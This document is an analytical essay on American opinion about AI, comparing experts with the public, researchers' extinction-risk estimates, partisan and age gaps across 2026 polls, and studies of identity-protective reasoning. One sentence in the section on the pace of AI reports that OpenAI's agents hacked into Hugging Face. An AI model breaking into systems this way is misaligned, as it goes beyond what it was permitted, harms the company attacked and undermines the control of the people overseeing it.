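People who work on AI were far less uneasy about it than the general public in Pew's 2024 surveys. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August and 1,013 AI experts between August and October for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, keeping only those who lived in the United States and confirmed that they worked on AI.

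| Answer | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will be good for the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
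| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The 36-point difference in the first row is four times the 9-point partisan gap that Pew found among the public that August, when Republicans were more concerned than Democrats. But few Americans work on AI, so this difference accounts for almost none of the disagreement nationwide.

Experts may worry less because they know more, because optimists choose careers in AI, or because they earn their living from it. Financial interest alone doesn't explain the table well. Experts are almost twice as likely as the public to predict job losses among truck drivers and slightly more likely to worry about false information, which we would not expect from people defending their industry.

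Employment seems to matter more when the question is about companies. Among experts at private companies, 39% had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at colleges and universities. The university figure was close to the public's that August (59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans), so on this question the company experts differed from both academics and the public. They may trust companies because they work for one, or they may have taken the job because they already trusted companies.

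Self-selection is harder to rule out. A student who fears AI is unlikely to spend five years improving it, and McClain and colleagues had no record of their experts' views before they entered the field. The experts are also much better educated than the public and probably better paid. Comparing them with chemists or lawyers of the same age would better show the effect of working on AI.

The experts' sex explains only a little of the gap between them and the public. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned. The overall figure was 47%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 42% would have been more excited than concerned, still nearly four times the public's 11%.

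The public's greater worry does not seem to come from expecting faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when three groups expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The typical answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 2037 among the public.

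### Researchers' estimates of the worst outcomes

People can be excited about AI and still think it could go terribly wrong. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked authors from five leading AI conferences and one journal how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It published the results, its fourth survey, in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). An expert who saw an 85% chance of AI going well and a 10% chance of catastrophe could honestly tell Pew that they were more excited than concerned.

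The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey, but this probably exaggerates how much opinion moved. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so if two or three in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median might not have changed.

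Nonresponse is a bigger problem. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. The previous round, which Grace (2024) presented in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, had a 15% response rate, and a commenter objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies to critics in general that misunderstandings of the method have led people to underrate it. But the error could be large. If the researchers who ignored the latest invitation were half as likely as the others to answer 10% or more, the true share would be about 28% instead of 51%. The survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

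An audience at Harvard University suggests how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at an event on the subject answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event began, their median answer was in the range from 40% to 60%, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023, though the organizers had also changed the wording and two years had passed.

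AI researchers disagree too much about extreme risk for their occupation to predict their position. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, 34% would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster than now, 29% if it continued at the current pace, and 34% if it developed more slowly. A much smaller poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 found a similar division. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers polled wanted to slow the most advanced systems, while 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

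More information about how fast AI is improving might not reduce disagreement among experts. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger and Kuusela (2026) concluded that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they have different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

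Individual researchers also take positions their employers might not want. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned because he thought the company's work was too dangerous, and employees of AI companies had signed an open letter that July. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI system could easily make a lethal virus.

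A financial explanation for these opinions would have to cover both sides. Hubinger's warning could hurt his employer's business, but careers in AI safety depend on people taking the risk seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares experts' estimates with those of superforecasters, who have less of a stake. Both groups estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, so the experts don't seem to be inflating this risk to make their field look important. The two groups could still disagree about the risk of extinction, a far more extreme outcome.

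### Technology workers and workers in exposed jobs

Many more people have worked in the technology industry without being AI experts. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Among people who had worked in technology, 43% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 41% of all respondents.

The technology workers were also more likely to have an opinion. 51% of them were not concerned, compared with 45% of all respondents. Among people who gave either answer, 46% of the technology workers and 48% of all respondents were concerned, so whether technology workers appear more or less concerned than everyone else depends on whether people without an opinion are counted. The question covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, and "ever worked in tech" could include a summer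 job in a phone shop. Still, these results don't suggest that the industry gives people a shared view of extinction.

YouGov found that 54% of technology workers thought some technology would probably become more intelligent than people, compared with 46% of all respondents. Technology workers were less concerned than people outside the industry about technology's effect on attention spans (64% against 72%). If they are more likely to expect smarter machines but no more worried about extinction than others are, they presumably don't assume that such machines would be deadly.

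Workers whose jobs AI could take have the most direct reason to worry. In Quinnipiac University polls, 24% of employed people in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026 were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. But 70% of adults in 2026 thought AI would reduce job opportunities in the country, so most of them apparently expected other people to lose their jobs.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a similar question in the spring, about losing one's job or having one's hours cut. Among people who were working, about 48% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans were worried. Democrats may more often have office jobs that AI can do, which would explain part of this gap. Or Democrats and Republicans in the same job may judge the danger differently. Neither poll groups workers by how much of their work AI could take over, so neither can separate these explanations. A poll could do so by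 comparing Democrats and Republicans in the same occupation.

### Age, sex, education and income

Other characteristics can make technology, occupation or party look more important than they are. Age is the most troublesome because its relation to concern has changed quickly. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited in Pew's yearly series.

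| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2024, the oldest group was 20 points more concerned than the youngest. By 2026 the difference was 4 points, and people aged 50 to 64 were the least concerned. Any study from 2023 or 2024 that left out age may therefore have a bias that would be smaller or reversed today.

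Worry about jobs probably explains part of the rise in young adults' concern. McClain and Park found that the share of people under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But that only brought them level with people aged 30 to 64, whose overall concern did not rise in the same way. Young adults must also be reacting to something else, perhaps AI's effects on creativity and human contact, since other Pew surveys found that they expect AI to damage both.

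Since young adults lean Democratic, their growing concern accounts for a small part of the reversal between the parties. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. If the younger group made up 10 percentage points more of the Democrats than of the Republicans, and the older group 10 points less, those changes would move the partisan gap by about 2.5 points (0.10 × 13 + 0.10 × 12), compared with an actual swing of 20.

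Sex explains even less of the partisan gap. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports that 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years. If women were 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans, this 7-point difference would produce a partisan gap of 0.7 points. The difference in optimism was larger, with 22% of men and 11% of women expecting AI to be good for society.

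Education and income could each raise or lower concern about AI. Better-educated people may be more likely to use AI at work and see its benefits, but they may also be more likely to have jobs it can do. Higher earners have more savings to fall back on, but also more salary to lose. A comparison of heavy users with non-users that doesn't account for education and income could attribute confidence to chatbot use when it comes from a secure income.

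### How these differences compare with the partisan gap

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey allows the fairest comparison, because the same 1,320 people answered every question. The table shows how much groups differed, in percentage points, in the share who expected AI to do harm over ten years. The last two rows show how much they differed in the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and the share who opposed a data center in their area.

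| Subject | Non-users minus heavy users | Under 30 minus 65 and over | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | +25 | +17 | +5 |
| Education and skills | +18 | +22 | +13 |
| Children's safety online | +11 | +9 | +9 |
| Accuracy of online news | +8 | +20 | +12 |
| Environment | +8 | +32 | +21 |
| Employment and jobs | +1 | +19 | +16 |
| Personal privacy | −1 | +8 | +9 |
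| Too little regulation | +8 | +4 | +22 |
| Opposition to a local data center | +4 | +13 | +15 |

AI use matters most on the broadest question. It hardly matters on jobs or privacy, where heavy users are as pessimistic as people who never use AI. Heavy users seem to have found enough good in AI to outweigh the harms they still expect. Party matters most on regulation. The margins of error are wide, about 10 points for differences by use, 11 by age and 7 by party, so only the larger differences between columns mean much.

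The table also overstates the importance of AI use and age, because those columns compare only the people at the two ends of a scale. A fairer measure is the share of the variation in answers that each grouping accounts for, where 100% would mean that knowing someone's group told you their answer. When this share is calculated using the number of people interviewed in each group, AI use accounts for about 3% of the variation in whether people expect harm to the country, and party for about 0.5%. On regulation, party accounts for about 5% and AI use for less than 1%. None of the three groupings accounts for much more than 5% of the variation on any question in the table.

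Differences in AI use can't explain the partisan gap either. In the same survey, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users, while 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans were non-users. Comparing Democrats and Republicans who use AI equally often would therefore barely shrink the gap, contrary to what the other-identities view predicts.

Party also predicts views on the pace of AI development better than age does. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those 60 and over thought AI was developing too fast. That 10-point gap is less than half the 22-point gap between the parties. YouGov asked about a technology ending the human race, which is closer to loss-of-control risk than anything Annenberg asked about. Concern was 46% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans,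 a 9-point gap, while people who had worked in technology differed from the public as a whole by 2 points.

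## Which questions about AI divide the parties

The polling firm YouGov ran two national surveys about AI in September 2026. CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from the first, held on September 16–18, that people's views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". The second, held on September 18–21, produced the 24-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who called the risks of AI "very serious". Opinion can't have changed that much in a few days, but the surveys used different questions, and the size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question.

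### The questions side by side

The table lists questions from 2026, starting with the largest Democratic lead. Several come from *AI Toplines* (2026), the results of a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution in developing AI. Others come from an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

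| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about technology's effect on the environment | YouGov, Feb. 18–Mar. 1, 2,177 adult citizens | 75% | 39% | +36 |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, adults | 66% | 36% | +30 |
| Risks of AI are "very serious" | YouGov, Sept. 18–21, adults | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI is developing "too fast" | AP-NORC, Sept. 24–28, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | +22 |
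| Would ban more powerful AI for now rather than have no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 1,007 likely voters | 73% | 56% | +17 |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, adults | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| Development of AI should pause | Politico, Sept. 13–15, 2,064 adults | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, Feb. 18–Mar. 1, 2,177 adult citizens | 46% | 37% | +9 |
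| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 1,007 likely voters | 87% | 82% | +5 |
| Very important for the government to keep AI under human control | AP-NORC, Sept. 24–28, 2,140 adults | about 80% | about 80% | about 0 |
| Support limits on sharing AI with China and other adversaries | AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 1,007 likely voters | 61% | 72% | −11 |
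| Concerned about technology's effect on moral values | YouGov, Feb. 18–Mar. 1, 2,177 adult citizens | 63% | 75% | −12 |

Politico's figures compare people by their 2024 presidential vote instead of their party.

### Goals, pace and policy

The parties have some different goals for AI, although their answers in the table on human control and speed are consistent with shared goals and disagreement about pace, severity and policy. The Los Angeles Times reports that Republicans in AP-NORC's September poll were more likely than Democrats to want the government to give high priority to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to give high priority to limiting environmental harm.

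The parties also agree on some policies. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, from Common Dreams, describes another Associated Press poll from September, in which about 60% of each party wanted limits on new data centers. In that poll, about two-thirds of Democrats but only 4 in 10 Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. A Republican can want limits on data centers because of water supplies or electricity bills without thinking of the limits as an environmental cause.

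The partisan gap in concern about AI's environmental impact may be growing. In a 2025 poll, the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago found that Democrats and Republicans differed by 13 points on the environmental impact of AI, less than on any other industry in the survey. Judging by the Associated Press figures, the gap was about 25 points a year later. The share of Democrats who were highly concerned had risen from about half, so Democrats probably account for most of the change.

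People can expect AI to have the same effect and still disagree about how much it matters, as polls on economic inequality show. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters whether AI would increase income inequality, reduce it or make no difference. More than 4 in 10 in each party expected an increase, which Fox called "rare bipartisan agreement". But about two months later, YouGov found a 26-point partisan gap on whether people were "concerned" about technology's effect on inequality, and the October poll found a 30-point gap on whether there was a "high risk" of more inequality. Words like "concerned" and "risk" imply that inequality is bad, and Democrats and Republicans disagreed about that long before AI. Some of the partisan gaps in the table therefore reflect differences in values more than differences in what people think AI will do.

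Dislike of the current government can also reverse the gap between the parties. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that the federal government had been working with AI companies to test advanced models before release, and gave arguments for and against the tests. Support for government testing was 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. Democrats favored stricter rules on most of the survey's other questions, so they probably objected to the Trump administration running the tests. When asked to choose between voluntary and required review in a question that did not name the administration, 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose required review.

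The alternatives a poll offers matter even more, and can make majorities of both parties appear to support or oppose stopping AI development. The AI Policy Institute's proposed ban would make it illegal to build more powerful AI systems until research had shown them to be safe. Majorities of both parties chose the ban when the only other choice was no regulation, but only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose it when the other choice was mandatory safety measures.

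### The pace of AI in June and September

The hardest conflict to explain is between two polls that found different partisan gaps on nearly the same question. In a YouGov (2026) poll of May 29–June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in late September, although the national totals in the two polls were almost identical, at 65% and 64%.

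The 17-point difference between the two gaps is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is roughly 11 points after adjusting for sample sizes. The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,604 adult citizens, with an overall margin of error of 3.5 points. AP-NORC Center (2026) polled 2,596 adults in April and reported margins of 3.8 points for Democrats and 4.3 for Republicans.

The polls also differed in how many people had no opinion. About 12% of YouGov's respondents didn't choose any of the three speeds, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one. In the YouGov poll, up to 9% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans had no opinion. But even if every undecided Democrat had said "too quickly" and no undecided Republican had, the gap between the parties would have been only 14 points.

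The remaining possible explanations are differences in wording, differences in how the pollsters find respondents, or a real change over the summer. Wording seems to matter, because YouGov got 71% on a similar question three weeks before it got 65%. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63%, with 16% not sure.

A real change in opinion is also plausible. Between June and late September, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, industry leaders and politicians called for a slowdown, and Trump dismissed calls for more regulation, as Pointer reported. If some Republicans sided with Trump, that could explain why the Republican share fell from 66% to 54%. The Democratic share rose from 71% to 76%. But comparing results from two different pollsters can't establish that opinion changed. YouGov could test this by repeating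 its June question word for word.

### Fear of extinction

Polls give very different totals for how many Americans fear that AI could wipe out humanity:

- 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- 63% told Politico that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.
- 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll.
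- 22% agreed in YouGov's June poll that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people), everyone on Earth will die.

One person could give all of these answers without contradiction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason to be concerned about it, but wouldn't call it likely or say that everyone will die. The totals differ mostly because some questions require a stronger belief than others. Whether the question names AI seems to matter less. In YouGov (2025), 37% of Americans in March and 43% in June were concerned about AI ending the human race, close to the 41% who were concerned about "a technology" doing so in early 2026.

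The partisan gap also depends on how much risk people must see to be counted as worried. In Politico's September poll, the same share of voters on the left and right, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding people who saw a "significant" risk brings the figures to 43% on the left and 34% on the right, a gap of 9 points. Including those who saw a "moderate" risk raises them to 72% and 61%, a gap of 11 points.

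A 10-point gap between the parties means more when few people give a particular answer than when about half do, so odds are useful for comparing extinction with jobs or the environment. The odds are the share who give that answer divided by the share who don't. For YouGov's question about the end of the human race, they are 0.46/0.54 among Democrats and 0.37/0.63 among Republicans, so the Democratic odds are about 1.5 times as high. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, the Democratic odds of seeing a high risk of extinction are 2.1 times the Republican odds.

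The ratio for jobs is 1.4 in Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) and 1.9 in Annenberg's summer survey. The ratio for the environment is 2.4 in Annenberg's survey and 4.7 in YouGov's. Fear of extinction is therefore about as sorted by party as worry about jobs, and less sorted than worry about the environment. AI could also lead to extinction without humans losing control of it, if people used it to make a deadly virus. The parties barely differ on the narrower question of whether humans should stay in control.

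The parties agreed more about extinction in 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported on a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The nearest figures from 2026 are Politico's, at 72% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. The comparison suggests that Democrats have hardly changed and Republicans have become less worried, but "could eventually" is a lower bar than Politico's "moderate risk".

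The AI Policy Institute's questions about caution give similar results. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that in June 2024, 75% of each party preferred a careful, controlled approach over racing to be first. In June 2026, the institute asked people to choose between safety review and helping American companies develop AI quickly, and 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose review. Almost all the change was again among Republicans, though the two questions aren't identical. Republican support for banning the export of powerful AI models to adversaries was 14 points higher than Democratic support in 2024 and 11 points higher on a similar question in 2026, so the parties did not draw apart on every subject.

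In the summer of 2023, Republicans led Democrats by 13 points on Pew's general question about concern, but by only 3 points on extinction. In 2026, Democrats lead by 7 points on the general question and by 9 to 16 on the extinction questions in the table. The parties once agreed more about extinction than about AI in general, but that no longer seems to be true.

### Statements that are easy to agree with

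Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This raises the share who agree in each party and makes the parties look more alike. If a share *a* of each party agrees with any statement, the measured gap between the parties is (1 − *a*) times the gap among everyone else.

The AI Policy Institute's June survey is useful for judging the size of this effect because it used several kinds of questions. In three of them, respondents agreed or disagreed with statements about controlling AI, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Support was between 82% and 86%, and the average partisan gap was under 4 points. In six others, respondents chose between a looser and a stricter approach to AI. On those, Democrats favored the stricter approach by an average of 10 points more than Republicans did.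 (The margin of error on any one of these gaps is up to about 10 points, so the averages mean more than the individual results.)

For acquiescence alone to shrink a 10-point gap to under 4, more than 60% of people would have to agree with every statement they were given. In YouGov's June poll, agreement with five statements about AI ranged from 83%, for a remark by Pope Leo about AI's inability to know what love and work mean, to 22%, for the claim about superintelligence. So at most 22% of that sample could have agreed with everything, which is far below 60% and would reduce a 10-point gap only to about 8.

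Most of the agreement must come from the content of the statements. An off switch sounds sensible, and respondents can support it without giving anything up, which isn't true of a choice between rules and speed. The statement about losing control also combines two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should address it. A person who doubts the first but likes the second may still agree with the statement.

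### Leaners

Pollsters also define the parties differently. AP-NORC, like Pew, counts people who lean toward a party as partisans, while interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) ask people whether they consider themselves "a Republican, a Democrat, an Independent, or what". The difference matters because many people only lean toward a party. About 30% of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey identified with neither party, but when asked, 29% of them leaned toward the Democrats and 33% toward the Republicans.

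YouGov's question about "very serious" risks drew agreement from 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov weighted its survey earlier in the year to be 31% Democratic and 33% Republican, leaving 36% outside the parties. If the same shares apply here and independents who lean toward either party answered like independents in general, counting them with that party would cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans from 24 points to about 18. If they answered like their party's committed partisans, the gap would stay at 24.

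A difference of up to 6 points is nearly as large as the gap on Pew's main question, so small gaps from different pollsters shouldn't be compared too closely. But leaners can't explain why AP-NORC found a much larger gap on the speed of AI than YouGov did in June, because AP-NORC includes them, which should have made its gap smaller.

### Polls by advocacy groups

The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, both want stricter rules, and both publish polls in which large majorities agree with them. In Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. Politico found only 48% support for a pause in September 2026, even though it interviewed people after a summer of alarming news about AI. The Future of Life Institute's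 condition that AI be proven safe probably raised support, because it implies that nobody has yet shown AI to be safe.

The order of questions can have a similar effect. The AI Policy Institute asked about losing control after six questions about testing and safety rules, two of which mentioned cyberattacks and bioweapons. Those questions probably made respondents think about risks, which would bias the totals more than the partisan gap, unless one party responds more strongly to such reminders.

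Advocates for regulation also have a reason to publicize small partisan gaps, since a politician is more likely to support a rule that both parties' voters want. That's a reason to read all the results, and the AI Policy Institute publishes its wording and figures by party. The same survey has a 1-point gap on whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can control it, and a 17-point gap on the ban.

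### How much voters care

Most voters who think AI is likely to end humanity don't rank it among their most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* conducted from May 29 to June 3. Of those voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely and didn't put AI in their top two.

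Only about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably cause human extinction and ranked it among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Thinking extinction likely made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue.

This is strange if people mean what they say. Some may think extinction is likely but centuries away, or that politicians can't prevent it. Others may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. He compared it to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how much the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022.

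The poll predates the hacking of Hugging Face and the public warnings of September, so AI may rank higher now. The much larger share in the midterm exit poll came from a question that included data centers. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 75% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans thought AI would become a more important political issue.

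## Whether identity shapes how people judge evidence about AI

Two people can read the same news about AI and disagree more afterward if each judges it by whether it suits their own side. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale University, argues that Americans judge evidence on climate change and gun control this way, a habit he calls identity-protective cognition. If people also do this with evidence about AI, better information may not reduce disagreement between the parties, and the best-informed partisans may disagree the most.

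### Why being wrong can pay

Kahan's argument starts from how little one person's belief affects the world. Suppose a bad decision about AI would cost each American $10,000, and one voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of changing that decision. Getting the facts right is then worth a tenth of a cent to that voter.

Disagreeing with friends and colleagues can do a person far more harm. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus on it a hoax. Colleagues might well shun either of them. People who depend on their peers for friendship and work are therefore better off personally if they believe what those peers believe. A post on the website of Kahan's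 research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, calls this "perfectly rational at an individual level".

In Kahan's account, people unconsciously seek out information that supports their group's view and find fault with information that doesn't. Almost anyone can tell what their friends think, even without scientific skill. People who are good with science and numbers feel the same pressure to agree with their group, but they are better at finding support for its view and explaining away evidence against it. So Kahan expects opposing groups to disagree more as their members' knowledge rises.

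Identity shapes how people judge evidence only under rare conditions, according to Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. Opposite answers to a factual question must first become signs of loyalty to opposing groups. Americans don't divide this way over antibiotics or cell phone radiation, and on such questions people with more scientific skill probably reach better answers.

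The cost argument assumes that people count only their own losses. In the example, the bad decision would cost about 340 million Americans $3.4 trillion in total, so a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing it is worth $340,000 to the country. A voter who cares about strangers therefore has good reason to get the facts right. Kahan could reply that praise and snubs from people we know affect our thinking more than calculations about national welfare do. That is plausible, but this psychological claim needs its own evidence.

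### Science literacy and climate change

The 2012 study tested a rival explanation, that people underrate the risk from climate change because they don't understand the science. Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate that risk from 0 to 10 and to answer basic science questions and 14 mathematical word problems. If this explanation were right, people with higher test scores should have been more worried. Instead, they were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

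People's values mattered much more than their scores. Kahan and colleagues found that "hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike collective interference with individuals, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who prefer equality and think society should look after people's needs, rated it at 7.4 on average.

Higher scores in science and mathematics were associated with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the two groups disagreed most among the highest scorers. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern on nuclear power.

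These correlations are very small. If ratings varied as much within each group as in the whole sample, where the standard deviation was 3.4 points, the gap between the groups would be about 3.6 points among members who scored one standard deviation below average and about 4.9 among those who scored one above. Even the members who knew least about science disagreed strongly, so skilled reasoning can't explain most of the divide.

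The study also can't show that anyone interpreted evidence in a biased way, because it didn't ask participants to evaluate any. People who know more science may simply read more of what their own side writes about it. Kahan and colleagues acknowledged that their interpretation needed experimental support.

### Skin cream and gun control

The 2017 paper reports such an experiment on 1,111 American adults. Each saw a small table of made-up results and had to say what it showed. Some tables compared patients who used a new skin cream with patients who didn't, and showed how many rashes got better or worse. Others compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't, and showed how many cities had a fall or rise in crime. Kahan and colleagues used the same numbers throughout and swapped only the column labels, so half the tables on each topic showed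 that the cream or ban worked and half showed that it backfired.

Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for the tables that would mislead anyone who didn't compare the proportions, and 59% of the participants gave the wrong answer. Suppose that 220 people who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 people who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. The users were less likely to get better (73%, compared with 83% of the others), but the cream can seem to work because 220 is by far the largest number.

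When the table was about skin cream, success depended on numeracy and had little to do with politics, and 75% of people in about the top tenth for numeracy were right. When it was about guns, only 57% of that group were right, and their errors followed their politics. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their side than when it suited the other side. Among partisans with low numeracy, the difference was 25 points.

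Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that numerate people did the harder calculation only when they disliked the obvious answer. Numeracy therefore helped them mainly when the correct answer supported their side.

The claim that numeracy makes the bias worse rests on a difference of 20 points (45 versus 25), with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4. The top tenth for numeracy included only about 110 people, and perhaps 55 of them saw a table about guns. The statistical model also used everyone else's answers, but little of its data came from highly numerate people.

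The pattern could also arise without any wish to protect an identity. Someone who has read for years that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to double-check a table that shows the opposite. Checking surprising results more carefully than expected ones is sensible, but it would still lead Democrats and Republicans to make mistakes on different tables.

### Later tests

Researchers who repeated or adapted the experiment have struggled to reproduce the finding that numeracy makes the bias worse. Ballarini and Sloman said they failed to reproduce the effect in an early study that tested a way of reducing bias. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their study was a convincing replication.

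In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 people with material on immigration. They found the political bias, but it was no stronger among more numerate people. According to the abstract, the sample was considerably smaller than planned, so the study could have missed a modest difference. In a 2018 Swedish experiment on immigration and crime, Lind and colleagues found that numeracy seemed to protect people against the bias, the opposite of Kahan's result.

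Two larger tests provide stronger evidence. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and four colleagues set their method in advance and used a sample large enough to detect the effect, but did not reproduce it. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand then tested a large sample of Americans selected at random instead of relying on volunteers. They reported their finding in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023).

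The case that numeracy makes partisans more biased in reading data is much weaker than it looked in 2017. People may still read a table in a way that suits their side, but they seem to do so at every level of numeracy. This matters for AI because Kahan's original result is sometimes taken as a reason not to bother educating the public about a disputed risk, and the later tests give little support to the fear that education would backfire.

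### How people can disagree without bias

Partisans can also reason correctly from the same evidence and still reach different conclusions. Suppose Ben thinks a claim about AI has a 20% chance of being true, and Ann gives it a 60% chance. Both read a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so each should multiply their odds by three. Ben's odds go from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%, and Ann's go from 1.5 to 4.5, or 82%. They are still 39 points apart.

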